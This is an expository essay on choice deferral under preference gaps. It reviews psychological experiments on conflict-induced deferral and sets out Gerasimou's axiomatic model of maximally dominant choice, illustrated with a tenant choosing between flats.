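# Choice deferral as a response to preference gaps

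## Preference gaps and the option of not choosing

Choice deferral means taking none of the options on offer, at least for now. *Reason-based choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993) illustrates it with a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who had decided to buy an encyclopedia for his children. The bookshop had two attractive ones. Schelling found it hard to choose between them and bought neither, although he would happily have bought either if it had been the only one there.

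This should not happen on the textbook account of choice, in which a buyer takes the option with the highest value to them, however hard the options are to compare. If each encyclopedia was worth more to Schelling than going without, adding a second one could not make going without the best option. One explanation is that he neither preferred one encyclopedia to the other nor found them equally good. An agent in that position has a preference gap, and the two options are incomparable for that agent.

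### Preference, indifference and preference gaps

Suppose a tenant has just moved to a city and is looking for a flat. Flat A is ten minutes from her work and costs £1,200 a month. Flat B is fifty minutes away and costs £850. Later she will also come across flat A+, which is identical to flat A but costs £1,180.

Economists usually start from a single relation, "at least as good as", written ≽. The tenant prefers A to B if A ≽ B holds for her and B ≽ A does not. She is indifferent if both hold, and she has a preference gap if neither does. Orthodox decision theory rules out gaps by assuming the axiom of completeness. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) states this axiom as the claim that an agent either prefers one of any two outcomes or is exactly indifferent between them. An agent with at least one gap therefore has incomplete preferences.

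A preference gap looks much like indifference to observers, and often to the person who has it. In both cases the tenant shrugs when someone asks which flat she prefers. Philosophers distinguish the two with the small improvement test, which Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, sets out for choices between options that serve several aims at once. The tenant prefers neither flat A nor flat B. The landlord of A then takes £20 off the rent. She certainly prefers this new offer, A+, to A, since it is the same flat for less money. If she had been indifferent between A and B, she would now prefer A+ to B, because A+ is better than something exactly as good as B. In symbols, A+ ≻ A and A ∼ B together imply A+ ≻ B, where ≻ stands for preference and ∼ for indifference. So if she still does not prefer A+ to B, she had a preference gap between A and B and was not indifferent.

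The inference holds only if her preferences are transitive and she noticed the improvement, since a tenant who overlooked the £20 would give the same answer. The test also works in only one direction. If the £20 does make her prefer A+, she may have been indifferent before, but she may equally have had a gap so narrow that £20 was enough to close it. Most gaps presumably close at some price, as few people would keep hesitating if flat A cost £300.

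Missing information is one source of gaps. The tenant may not have tried the commute from flat B, and an hour on the train might tell her all she needs. Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, calls this kind of incompleteness tentative, because more facts or more thought could allow the agent to rank the options. He contrasts it with assertive incompleteness, which remains when the reasoning is finished. In his example, Ashraf can stop one of two terrorist attacks but not both. One would destroy the historic city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people somewhere else. Sen argues that Ashraf may finish reasoning and conclude that neither saving Nineveh nor saving the thousand is at least as good as the other. He can still rank other pairs, such as the loss of Nineveh against the loss of all Syria.

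Wang makes the same point with Sartre's story about one of his students, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying at home with his elderly mother. On Wang's reading, the student could have known exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer, and still not have known how to weigh one against the other. A minority of philosophers and decision theorists, the epistemicists, disagree and hold that such choices are always hard because of some kind of ignorance.

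Wang, like many philosophers, calls two options with a preference gap between them "incommensurable". Sen objects to equating the two ideas, because commensurability is about measuring things in one unit, and people routinely make sensible choices between things that share no unit. Someone who loves bananas and hates apples can easily choose between them. A preference gap depends on how a particular agent ranks the two options, so another tenant offered the same two flats might choose flat B without hesitation.

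### Dominant and undominated options

The options available in one decision make up a menu. An option is dominant if it is at least as good as every other option on the menu, and undominated if nothing on the menu is preferred to it. For a menu M:

- x is dominant in M if x ≽ y for every y in M;
- x is undominated in M if there is no y in M with y ≻ x.

Sen calls dominant options optimal and undominated options maximal. Every dominant option is undominated, but the converse is guaranteed only if the agent's preferences are complete. Suppose they are complete and nothing on the menu is preferred to x. For any other option y, the agent then either prefers x to y or is indifferent between them. Either way, x is at least as good as y, so x is dominant. The two categories therefore coincide for an agent without preference gaps.

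When an agent has a preference gap, an option can be undominated without being dominant. On the menu of A and B, both flats are undominated and neither is dominant. On the menu of A and A+, the cheaper version of A is dominant. On the menu of all three, A+ dominates A, but the gap between A+ and B remains, so no flat is dominant. If the agent's preferences are transitive, a finite menu always contains at least one undominated option, but it may not contain a dominant one. An agent who insists on the best available option will therefore sometimes find none, even when every flat on the menu would do.

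(Psychologists often use "dominated" more narrowly, for an option that is worse on some attribute and better on none. A flat that is further away and dearer than another is dominated in that sense too, given a tenant who dislikes both commuting and paying rent.)

Economists' usual standard for consistency across menus is the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference (WARP), which says that if an agent chooses x and rejects y from one menu, she never chooses y from a menu where x is available. Suppose the tenant views A and B on Monday and chooses A. On Tuesday a third flat comes onto the market, and with all three available she chooses B. This violates WARP, because the arrival of a flat she doesn't want has reversed her choice between A and B, though neither of them has changed.

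The axiom's implications for a tenant who walks away on Tuesday depend on whether walking away counts as choosing. Gerasimou (2016), in *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral*, uses "decision" to cover both choosing an option and deferring, and applies WARP only to choices.

### Declining, delaying and handing over

An agent who defers keeps her outside option, which is whatever she has while she has chosen nothing from the menu. For the tenant it might be a friend's sofa, and for Schelling a house without an encyclopedia. Sometimes the outside option is better than anything on the menu, and then deferral needs no special explanation, as when a tenant sees two damp basements and keeps the sofa. Deferral is puzzling in cases like Schelling's, where the outside option is worse than every option on the menu.

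Deferral takes three forms, which differ in what happens next and in who eventually decides.

An agent who *declines* rejects every option on the menu and does not plan to return to it. The tenant tells both landlords no and is left with her outside option until something else turns up.

An agent who *delays* keeps the decision for herself and expects to make it later. By then the menu may have changed, perhaps because somebody else has rented flat B, and she may know more or have thought more. Delay usually has a disadvantage, and Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) included one in the laboratory experiments reported in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*. Participants saw menus of headphones and could either select a pair or answer "I'm not choosing now". Those who deferred could be made to choose at the end of the session, and if they then won the headphones, they lost £1 in one experiment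 and 50p in the other for having waited.

An agent who *hands over* lets someone else decide. The tenant asks her partner to choose and moves into whichever flat the partner names. The decision gets made, perhaps at once, and the outside option may last no longer than a phone call, but the agent gives up control over the result. Wang describes a large-scale case in which researchers simulated hundreds of policies for sharing out donated livers, found those that could not be improved in one respect without loss in another, and left the choice among them to policy-makers. Tossing a coin is different because it involves no one else's judgement, and the agent who follows the result takes one of the options without preferring it.

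Declining to choose and delaying the choice are hard to tell apart at the time. Schelling may have left the shop meaning to think it over, and Shafir and colleagues remark that people in his position may put the decision off "perhaps indefinitely". Handing the choice to someone else is easier to identify, because that person has to be told.

None of the three is the same as keeping what one already has. If the tenant had a lease on a third flat and could renew it, renewing would be another option with its own rent and commute, and she would be choosing it. Gerasimou illustrates the difference with insurance. Someone who keeps an existing policy has chosen it over its rivals, out of preference or perhaps status quo bias. Someone who has no policy, looks at the same list and buys nothing has chosen none of them and remains uninsured, which may be worse than holding any policy on the list. Gerasimou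 notes that Samuelson and Zeckhauser relied on this difference in the 1980s when they looked for status quo bias among Harvard employees choosing health plans, by comparing people who already had a plan with people who had none. An observer can therefore treat renewing a lease as weak evidence that the tenant likes the flat, but cannot infer that she likes the sofa from the fact that she sleeps on it.

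### Why deferral is missing from most theory and most experiments

Choice theorists describe an agent by a rule that assigns to each menu the options she would choose from it. They nearly always assume that she chooses at least one option from any nonempty menu. Gerasimou calls this assumption Nonemptiness, states it as an explicit axiom so that he can drop it, and reports finding only a handful of earlier papers that relaxed it. Under Nonemptiness, deferral can occur in the model only if the theorist adds "do nothing" to the menu as an option with its own value.

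Economists often assume that preferences are complete. Those who define preference through observed choice infer a preference from whatever the agent takes, so an agent who always takes something never appears to have a gap. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) points out that the founding works on expected utility, by von Neumann and Morgenstern and by Savage, also include completeness among their axioms. Part of the appeal is convenience, since complete and transitive preferences over a finite set of options can be represented by one number per option, which makes the mathematics far easier. But the axioms fit hard situations less well than easy ones. *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (Sen, 1997) notes in its abstract that choices may have to be made whether or not the agent has finished judging. A theory based only on the choice cannot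 distinguish these two cases.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe forced choice, in which the participant must take one of the options, as the norm in experimental economics. They quote Luce and Raiffa's 1957 warning that "intransitivities often occur when a subject forces choices between inherently incomparable alternatives". A forced choice also looks like a preference whether or not the participant had one. In a study by Slovic, described by Shafir and colleagues, people filled in a missing amount to make two gift packages of cash and coupons equally attractive. When they had to choose between the packages a week later, about 88% took the one with more of whichever they considered more important, cash or coupons.

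Letting people choose several options at once removes part of the problem. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, gave 138 participants 50 menus of gift-card pairs and let them select as many pairs as they liked from each, with payments that discouraged them from including anything they liked less. The choices of 100 participants came close to those of an agent with complete preferences, and for 83% of those participants, the best-fitting preferences contained at least one indifference. Ordinary single-choice experiments would miss this indifference. But the design still required everyone to select something, so a participant who selected two pairs because they could not compare them would have left the same record as one who found them equally good.

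A few experimenters have let people avoid choosing. Cailloux and Destercke mention one study in which participants could say outright that two options were incomparable. They also mention a proposal by Danan and Ziegelmeyer to infer incomparability when someone will pay a small price to postpone the decision.

There are five views of deferral in such cases. Many psychologists hold that people defer because choosing involves conflict. Some economists treat deferral as consistent choice by agents with incomplete preferences, who take a dominant option if there is one and defer otherwise. Other accounts explain it as a way of keeping options open and avoiding regret. A fourth view is that AI agents should hand incomparable options to their principal, the person on whose behalf they act. A rival view is that the agent should pick one or settle the matter itself. The views disagree about what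 deferral reveals about preferences, whether it is rational when every option is better than none, and whether an AI agent can tell that it faces a gap.

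## The view that people defer because choosing involves conflict

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir (1992) generalized Schelling's experience in the bookshop. In *Choice under Conflict*, they proposed that people are more likely to put off a choice, or to look for more options, when the available options conflict. Flats A and B conflict because A has the shorter commute and B has the lower rent. If the hypothesis is right, adding an attractive option to a menu, or replacing a poor option with a good one, can make people less likely to choose anything from it.

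### What a value maximiser would do

Tversky and Shafir contrast their hypothesis with value maximisation, the textbook account that Schelling's behaviour contradicts. Let u(o) be the value of an agent's outside option. Ties aside, a value maximiser defers only if u(o) exceeds the value of every option on the menu, so adding an option cannot make a value maximiser defer who would otherwise have chosen.

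The argument also applies to groups of people with different tastes, because everyone who defers from the larger menu would also have deferred from the smaller one. If researchers assign people to the two menus at random, deferral should therefore be no more common with the larger menu, apart from chance differences. Shafir and colleagues call the general principle the regularity condition: enlarging a menu cannot increase the share of people who take an option that was already there, including the option of taking nothing.

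All of this assumes that u(o) stays fixed. A tenant who finds two good flats on her first morning may conclude that the city has many good flats and that she should keep looking. The second flat has then raised the value of waiting, so she can defer and still maximise value. Several of the experiments include features meant to rule out this explanation.

### Compact-disc players, gambles and pens

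In the best-known study, students imagined they were thinking of buying a compact-disc player and passed a shop with a one-day clearance sale. They could buy a player or wait until they had learned more about the models. Each group saw one of three sets of options, and Shafir and colleagues report the following results.

| Menu | Students | Bought the Sony | Bought the Aiwa | Waited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
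| Popular Sony at $99 | 121 | 66% | not on offer | 34% |
| The same Sony, and a top-of-the-line Aiwa at $169 | 124 | 27% | 27% | 46% |
| The same Sony, and an inferior Aiwa at $105 | 62 | 73% | 3% | 24% |

Adding the good Aiwa raised the share who waited from 34% to 46%. If the groups were alike, at least 12 in every 100 students would have bought the Sony when it was the only option but nothing when the good Aiwa was also available. Swapping the good Aiwa for the bad one made the menu worse and roughly halved the share who waited. Value maximisers would not wait less after this swap, since anyone who prefers waiting to both the Sony and the good Aiwa should also prefer it to the Sony and the bad one.

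The rise in the Sony's share, from 66% to 73%, is weaker evidence because it is small for groups of this size. Shafir and colleagues also report a significance test for the difference in waiting between the two larger menus, but not for this rise. Some of the waiting may have a cause other than conflict. A student who knows little about compact-disc players has more use for a product review when two good players are on sale.

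That explanation is much less plausible for the experiment with gambles. Participants first read all 12 possible gambles, and they knew that they would play the one they chose and be paid in proportion to their winnings. Some then chose between a 65% chance of $15 and a 30% chance of $35. Others chose between the same 65% chance of $15 and a 65% chance of $14, which is plainly worse. Before choosing, anyone could pay $1 to add one more gamble, drawn at random from the list, to their options.

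An extra gamble is worth paying for only if it might beat the best one already available. The 65% chance of $15 was on both menus, so the best gamble on the conflicting menu was at least as good as the best on the other, and participants should have been no more likely to pay for another gamble there. In a parallel version about student flats, participants chose either between a flat at $290 a month, 25 minutes from campus, and one at $350, 7 minutes away, or between flats at $290 and $330, both 25 minutes away. On average, participants asked for another option 64% of the time when the options conflicted and 40% of the time when one was clearly better.

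The gambles provide cleaner evidence than the flats. Anyone who kept searching for a flat risked losing one or both of the flats they had already found. Someone who has found two good flats has a better fallback if one is lost, so even a value maximiser has some reason to search more.

Tversky and Shafir also ran a test in which students could not postpone the choice. Eighty students filled in a short questionnaire for $1.50 and could then swap the money for a prize that normally cost a little over $2. When the only prize was a metal Zebra pen, 75% took it. When they could choose either the Zebra or a pair of plastic Pilot pens, only 47% took a prize. Adding the second prize roughly doubled the share who kept the cash, from 25% to 53%. These students were not holding out for a better pen, since none could turn up later. However, they kept money they already had, which is not quite the same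 as choosing nothing.

### Looking for a reason

Shafir and colleagues explain these results by proposing that people choose by looking for reasons they can give to themselves or to others. When the Sony is the only option, its popularity, low price and one-day sale are reasons to buy it. When a good Aiwa is also available, those reasons are no longer enough, because there are also reasons to buy the Aiwa and the buyer must justify passing it over. An inferior Aiwa has the opposite effect, because the Sony's superiority to it is another reason to buy the Sony.

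Shafir and colleagues describe a study by Simonson and Tversky in which an inferior option helped in this way. When 106 people chose between $6 and an elegant Cross pen, 36% took the pen. A second group of 115 could also choose a distinctly less attractive pen. Only 2% did, but 46% took the Cross pen. The difference between 36% and 46% is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

The clearest evidence that reasons affect deferral comes from an experiment in which the options did not conflict. Students imagined that they had just taken a hard examination and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii, with an offer that expired the next day. Of the 67 who imagined that they had passed, 54% bought the holiday, as did 57% of the 67 who imagined that they had failed. Another 66 imagined that they would not learn their result until the day after the offer expired, but could pay a non-refundable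 $5 to hold the price until then. Only 32% of them bought the holiday outright, and 61% paid the $5.

Most students in the first two groups wanted the holiday, so for many in the third group the result would not have changed their choice. Shafir and colleagues suggest that students who have passed go to Hawaii as a reward and those who have failed go for consolation, while students who do not yet know their result have neither reason. If so, people will pay to postpone a choice because they lack a definite reason for it, even when they would make the same choice either way.

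The account's weakness is that almost anything can count as a reason, so a theorist can usually find one after the event. Shafir and colleagues concede this. They also do not rely on what people say about their own reasons, because people are often wrong about what moved them. Support for the theory therefore has to come from predictions that do not follow from value maximisation. One such prediction concerns choosing and rejecting. In a study with 170 participants, half decided which of two divorced parents should have custody of a child, and half decided which parent should be denied it. One parent was average in every respect. The other had a very close relationship with the child and a good income, but also travelled a great deal for work and had minor health problems. In the first group, 64% awarded custody to the second parent, and in the other group, 55% denied that parent custody.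 According to the theory, people look for strengths when they choose and for weaknesses when they reject, and this parent had more of both.

### Closeness and the effect of practice

In *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, Dhar (1997) proposed that people defer when two options are close in overall attractiveness, however many features they differ on. He doubted that more trade-offs would cause more deferral, as they should if trade-offs cause it. He tested his proposal in seven studies with students.

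The first study had 190 participants, who considered speakers, answering machines, laptops and electric shavers. Some saw one product in each category, and others saw it next to a rival of about equal appeal or next to an inferior one. An equally attractive rival raised the share who bought nothing by 11 percentage points on average, and an inferior one lowered it by 14. It made little difference whether the attractive rival differed on two features or on four. For example, 62% bought speakers when they saw only one pair, compared with 52% when the rival pair differed on two features and 50% when it differed on four. With only about fifty people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of the extra trade-offs, but the same pattern appeared in a second study with 300 students.

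That second study also addressed the concern that shoppers might infer something about the market from the menu. Every student first looked at the same five products, all sold somewhere in a local chain of shops, and then imagined visiting a branch that stocked only one or two of them, so they could learn nothing new from the menu about what else existed. For laptops, 32% left without buying when the branch had one model, 46% to 48% when it had two of about equal appeal, and 12% when the second was inferior.

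Dhar then asked 30 students to think aloud as they decided. Those who deferred between two attractive options voiced about as many thoughts in favour of one as of the other, an average of 2.6 and 2.4. Those who chose voiced an average of 2.6 thoughts in favour of the option they took and 1.4 in favour of the other. The students who deferred also voiced more thoughts overall, so they were not avoiding the effort of comparing.

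Two later studies kept the options the same and changed what students did before choosing, with opposite results. In one, students rated how much each feature of two options inclined them towards or against that option. Deferral rose by an average of 17 percentage points across holidays, blind dates, courses and flats; for blind dates it rose from 38% to 60%. Rating the features had made students judge the two options as closer in attractiveness. In the other study, students put a price on each difference, such as how many extra dollars they would pay for an answering machine with one more outgoing message. Deferral fell by an average of 15 points; for answering machines it fell from 32% to 16%.

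Both exercises made students consider the features one at a time. Rating the features probably left them with a list of points for and against, whereas pricing them gave amounts they could add up. A tenant who has decided that ten minutes of commuting is worth £80 a month can work out which flat she should take. Sen would presumably call a preference gap tentative if it can be closed this easily. It is less clear whether the students already had a rate of exchange between the features or made one up because they were asked. Dhar leans towards the view that people construct their preferences as they choose.

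To check whether pricing just makes people readier to buy, he repeated the exercise with 160 students who had one clearly better option. Deferral fell by only 3 points, which could easily be chance. That fits his account, although few of these students deferred in the first place, so deferral had less room to fall.

People also deferred less when they could avoid comparing the options. In a study with 280 students, some could take both of two attractive options, such as two cassettes or two elective courses, and others could take only one. The share who took nothing was 21 percentage points lower among those who could take both. A student who had rejected both cassettes, or who expected to find better ones, would have had no reason to take them just because both were allowed. It seems that many who deferred wanted the options but could not decide between them.

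### Physicians, and results in the other direction

Most of these participants were students making imaginary purchases. In *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives*, Redelmeier and Shafir (1995) looked for the same behaviour among people with expertise and serious decisions to make. They posted medical scenarios to family physicians in Ontario, and 287 (77%) replied. In one scenario, the physicians decided whether to start a patient on a drug, and 72% prescribed one when a single drug was available, but only 53% did when there were two to choose between. Redelmeier and Shafir concluded that the difficulty of deciding between the drugs had led some physicians to start neither. They found similar discrepancies among neurologists and neurosurgeons deciding about artery surgery and among legislators deciding about hospital closures.

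A recent trial found the opposite. In *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025) gave 402 American physicians two scenarios. One was an updated version of the 1995 case, about a patient with hip osteoarthritis. The existing plan was to refer the patient to a surgeon, and the physicians could also start an anti-inflammatory drug. The share who departed from the plan rose from 57.5% with one drug on offer to 67.8% with two. In the other scenario, a patient with back pain had asked for more of an opioid, and the share who switched to an anti-inflammatory rose from 30.5% with one alternative to 56.4% with two or more. The trial was preregistered, and Altinger and colleagues note that another team failed to reproduce the 1995 result in 2006.

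The drugs in the new trial had similar risks, benefits and dosing, and each physician saw a random selection from a longer list. Many physicians may have regarded them as interchangeable and picked any one. Dhar similarly expects a choice between two cans of Coke to be trivial, because people are indifferent between them. The two drugs in the original survey may have been harder to rank. Altinger and colleagues also suggest that physicians could have read a list with several anti-inflammatories on it as a recommendation to use one. But the effect reversed even in one of their scenarios that closely follows the original, so the 1995 figures are weak evidence about experts.

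Adding a second option sometimes makes shoppers more likely to buy. In *Single Option Aversion*, Mochon (2013) found that offering people only one option can increase their desire to search, so someone may buy a Sony DVD player when another model is beside it but refuse the same player when it is the only one offered. A lone option is therefore an unreliable baseline. Comparisons that always offer two options, and vary only whether one is clearly better, avoid this problem.

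### Handing the choice to someone else

The participants in these studies could wait, search or keep what they had, but they could not ask someone else to decide. In *Delegating Decisions* (2018), Mary Steffel and Elanor Williams found that people are more willing to delegate difficult choices than easy ones. They attribute this to the regret people expect to feel if they choose badly themselves. In *Passing the Buck* (2016), they and Jaclyn Perrmann-Graham found that people are also more willing to delegate when the consequences will fall on someone else, especially when the options are unappealing. They attribute this to a wish to avoid responsibility and blame.

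So conflict seems to prompt delegation, but much of the appeal of delegating is not being the one who chose. Conflict alone would not obviously explain why it matters so much who is affected, although weighing rent against commuting can be harder on behalf of somebody else. Someone who wants to avoid blame might also delegate a choice when she has a clear preference, for example if she expects her partner to dislike both flats.

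Blame may play some part when people choose for themselves. Shafir and colleagues cite evidence that an inferior option steers people more strongly towards a similar but better one when they expect to have to justify their decision to others. But blame can hardly explain the gambles, where nobody else stood to lose and the participants had no one to answer to.

### Deferral as a mistake

Researchers who hold this view usually regard deferral under conflict as a departure from rational choice. If a shopper would gladly have bought the Sony but buys nothing because the shop also had a good Aiwa, she has done worse by her own standards, at least if the sale ends that day. Some students in the Hawaii experiment agreed to pay $5 for information that would not have changed their plans. Redelmeier told the Stanford University News Service in 1995 that family physicians, brain specialists and health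 policy-makers share a "cognitive bias" with college students.

These people fall short of value maximisation, a standard that gives every option a number and so presupposes complete preferences. The experiments are good evidence that many people do not choose by comparing fixed numbers. A student who could not rank the Sony against the Aiwa had no such numbers to compare, and it takes a further argument to show that she should have bought one anyway.

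The experiments also do not establish that a person who defers has a preference gap. Conflict has no precise definition, as Dhar observes, and in practice researchers identify it by the options' competing advantages or by the difficulty that people feel. A tenant may agonise over two flats because the choice matters so much to her or because she dislikes giving anything up, and still prefer one of them. She can also have a gap and feel no difficulty, if she is happy to toss a coin.

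Dhar comes closest to the distinction when he separates indifference, not caring which option one gets, from indecision, not knowing which one prefers and not being sure that one wants the two equally. But he measured closeness mostly through averages. Before the first study, 50 students rated the products, and he treated two products as equally attractive if their mean ratings did not differ significantly. Means can also match when half the students strongly prefer one product and half strongly prefer the other, in which case nobody has a preference gap. In the study with feature ratings, he compared each student's own scores for the two options. But a student who gave both holidays a seven out of nine might have been indifferent or unable to compare them, and the study did not test which by slightly improving one of the holidays.

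## The view that deferral is consistent choice with incomplete preferences

In a 2018 *Economic Journal* paper, the economist Gerasimou modelled an agent who can behave as Schelling did and still choose consistently. Her preferences stay the same from menu to menu, and she takes only an option she considers at least as good as every other one available. But her preferences may have gaps, and when these leave a menu without a dominant option, she takes nothing.

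Gerasimou calls this rule maximally dominant choice. He derives it from four axioms about behaviour, which an observer could check by offering the agent different menus.

### Four axioms for an agent who may take nothing

Let X be a finite set that contains every option the agent might face, so that each menu is a subset of X. A choice correspondence C assigns to each menu M the set C(M) of options in M that she would be willing to take. C(M) can contain several options, and she defers at M if C(M) = ∅. The model does not distinguish declining from delaying or handing over, although Gerasimou adds a second period in an extension.

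The axioms apply to all options x and y and all menus M and N.

| Axiom | Condition |
|---|---|
| Desirability | C({x}) = {x} |
| WARP | If x ∈ C(M), y ∈ M, y ∉ C(M) and y ∈ C(N), then x ∉ N |
| Contraction Consistency | If x ∈ C(M) and x ∈ N ⊂ M, then x ∈ C(N) |
| Strong Expansion | If x ∈ C(M), y ∈ M and y ∈ C(N), then x ∈ C(M ∪ N) |

Under Desirability, the agent takes an option whenever it is the only one on the menu. The axiom excludes the ordinary reason for deferring, that nothing available is good enough. A tenant who satisfies it would rather live in any of the flats than stay on her friend's sofa.

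WARP means the same as before. Gerasimou thinks it is, if anything, more compelling when the agent is free to defer. Choosing flat A over flat B is better evidence of a preference when the person could have taken neither than when she had to take one of them.

Under Contraction Consistency, if the tenant would take A+ from a list of three flats, she would still take it after one of the other two had gone. Taking it from the longer list suggests that she finds it at least as good as every other flat there, including the one that remains. If she took nothing from the shorter list, she would be passing up her most preferred flat. An agent who always takes something satisfies this axiom whenever she satisfies WARP. But if she may defer, she can satisfy WARP and still violate Contraction Consistency, because WARP compares only the options she takes, and she takes none when she defers.

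Strong Expansion, an axiom Gerasimou believes to be new, extends transitivity from preferences to choices when menus are merged. Suppose one letting agency offers the tenant A+ and A, and she would take A+. A second agency offers A and several other flats, and she would take A. If the agencies merge their lists, she should be willing to take A+, since she finds A+ at least as good as A, and A at least as good as everything on the second list.

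### From the axioms to the rule and back

A preorder is a relation ≽ that is reflexive, meaning that x ≽ x for every x, and transitive. It may be incomplete. Gerasimou's theorem is that C satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a unique preorder ≽ on X such that, for every menu M,

C(M) = {x ∈ M : x ≽ y for every y ∈ M}.

The right-hand side is the set of dominant options in M. When there are none it is empty, and the agent defers.

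An agent who follows the rule satisfies the axioms. Desirability holds because x ≽ x, which makes an option dominant when it is alone. Contraction Consistency holds because an option at least as good as everything on a menu is at least as good as everything on any part of it. For Strong Expansion, x is at least as good as everything in M, including y, and y is at least as good as everything in N, so by transitivity x is at least as good as everything in both. For WARP, suppose she takes x and rejects y from M, but takes y from N when x is also available. Then y ≽ x, and x is at least as good as everything in M, so by transitivity y is dominant in M too and she would not have rejected it.

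The other direction constructs the preferences from behaviour. Write x ≽ y if there is some menu containing y from which the agent would take x. Desirability makes this relation reflexive. To see that it is transitive, suppose x ≽ y and y ≽ z, so that she would take x from some menu M that contains y, and y from some menu N that contains z. Strong Expansion then implies that she would take x from M ∪ N, which contains z, so x ≽ z.

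It remains to show that she takes exactly the dominant options. If she would take x from M, then x ≽ y for every y in M by the definition of ≽. Conversely, if x is dominant in M, then for each y in M she would take x from some menu containing y. By repeated use of Strong Expansion, she would take x from the union of these menus. Since M is part of that union, she would also take x from M by Contraction Consistency. The preorder is unique because any preorder that fits the rule must have x ≽ y exactly when she would take x from {x, y}.

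That last step assumes the observer knows what the agent would do when offered each pair. In an earlier version of their paper, Costa-Gomes and colleagues identified conditions for the same rule on general collections of menus, which are closer to the data an experimenter has.

WARP is redundant among the theorem's four axioms. The proof doesn't use it, and it follows from Contraction Consistency and Strong Expansion. Suppose the agent takes x and rejects y from M, and takes y from N although x is there. Then she would take y from M ∪ N by Strong Expansion, and therefore from M by Contraction Consistency, which contradicts the rejection. Gerasimou's working paper includes an example meant to show that WARP is independent of the other axioms, but the agent in it also violates Strong Expansion: she would take w from {w, x} and x from {x, z}, but not w from {w, x, z}.

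Adding Nonemptiness to the axioms requires the agent to always choose something. The preorder must then be complete, and the rule becomes ordinary utility maximisation. The textbook agent is therefore a special case, with no gaps in its preferences.

### The tenant's menus

The tenant prefers A+ to A and has a preference gap between B and each of them. A fourth flat, D, is five minutes from her work and costs £800 a month. It is closer and cheaper than the other three, and she prefers it to all of them. The table shows what she does under Gerasimou's rule and what she would do if she were willing to take any undominated flat.

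| Menu | Takes a dominant flat or defers | Takes any undominated flat |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | A |
| A+ | A+ | A+ |
| B | B | B |
| A, A+ | A+ | A+ |
| A, B | defers | A or B |
| A+, B | defers | A+ or B |
| A, A+, B | defers | A+ or B |
| any menu with D | D | D |

The tenant who defers never violates WARP. She rejects options only when she chooses A+ over A or D over the rest, and she never reverses either choice. Her behaviour also matches Schelling's in the bookshop.

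The tenant who takes any undominated flat does violate WARP. She would take B but not A from the menu of A, A+ and B, yet she would take A from the menu of A and B.

That violation may look harmless, since she rejects A from the longer menu because of A+, not B. Lombardi, in *What Kind of Preference Maximization Does the Weak Axiom of Revealed Non-inferiority Characterize?*, describes a weaker standard that she does meet: no option she would take is worse than another on the menu, and every option she rejects is worse than some option she would take. Economists who adopt this standard would not call her irrational.

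Gerasimou has a further argument, which concerns losses. Suppose the tenant has A+ and someone offers to swap it for B. Neither is better for her, so she may accept. Someone then offers to swap B for A, and she may accept that too. She now pays £20 a month more for the flat she started with. A tenant who swaps only for something at least as good keeps A+ throughout. (A tenant could also stay out of trouble by always taking the flat with the shorter commute whenever she has a gap, but her choices would then look like those of someone with complete preferences.)

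The tenant who defers satisfies WARP only if we apply it just to the flats she takes. If taking nothing also counts as an option on every menu, she violates the axiom, because she takes A when it is the only flat available but takes nothing when B is available too.

Gerasimou also uses the rule to explain choice overload, the finding that people sometimes defer more often from large menus than from small ones. As a menu grows, even its most promising option is more likely to be incomparable with another option. This explanation fits evidence that the effect disappears when researchers add an option that is clearly better than the rest, just as the tenant stops deferring when D arrives.

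But the rule is demanding on long menus. Suppose the tenant could compare two flats only when one was at least as close and at least as cheap as the other. She would never take a flat from a list unless it was both the closest and the cheapest. Few lists contain such a flat, yet most people who look for somewhere to live end up renting. The rule can describe them only if they are willing to trade rent against commuting over a fairly wide range, which would make the gaps in their preferences much narrower than the tenant's.

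The incomplete preferences can also belong to a group. One of Gerasimou's examples is a planner who ranks one policy at least as high as another only if every citizen does. Similarly, a couple looking for a flat might take one only when both find it at least as good as every other. They would then be following maximally dominant choice, even if each of them has complete preferences.

### Telling indifference from a gap

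If an agent follows the rule, an observer can tell her gaps from her indifference. By Gerasimou's criterion, for any two options x and y:

- she prefers x to y if there is a menu from which she would take x and reject y;
- she is indifferent if, whenever both are available and she would take one of them, she would also take the other, and there is at least one such menu;
- she has a preference gap if she never takes either while the other is available.

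Suppose the flat next door to A is identical to it and has the same rent. The tenant would gladly take either of these two, but when offered A and B she takes neither. Two-option menus are enough to settle every case because, by Contraction Consistency, if she will not take a flat from a pair, she will not take it from any larger menu containing that pair. The observer does not need to improve one flat and ask again, as the small improvement test requires.

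In practice, an observer has to find out whether a person would take either option, and a single purchase does not show this. An experimenter therefore has to let people select several options as well as none. Gerasimou (2026) did so in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* and reports that participants with incomplete preferences often showed the predicted difference between indifference and preference gaps.

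Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, had already proposed a way to detect gaps in agents who do not defer. They weakened WARP and showed that an observer may be able to distinguish a gap from indifference by the agent's choices. In their approach a gap appears as a violation of WARP. The tenant who takes any undominated flat would take either A or B when those are the only two. If A+ were also available, she would no longer take A, though she could still take B. If she were indifferent between A and B, she would treat them alike in every menu that contained both.

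In *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022) apply the method to people who choose differently on different occasions. In one example, which has the same structure as the flats, someone always chooses A+ over A but chooses B half the time, whether the alternative is A or A+. This is the small improvement test applied to a record of choices, and again indifference cannot explain the pattern. Ok and Tserenjigmid find it much more reasonable to suppose that she is indecisive about B.

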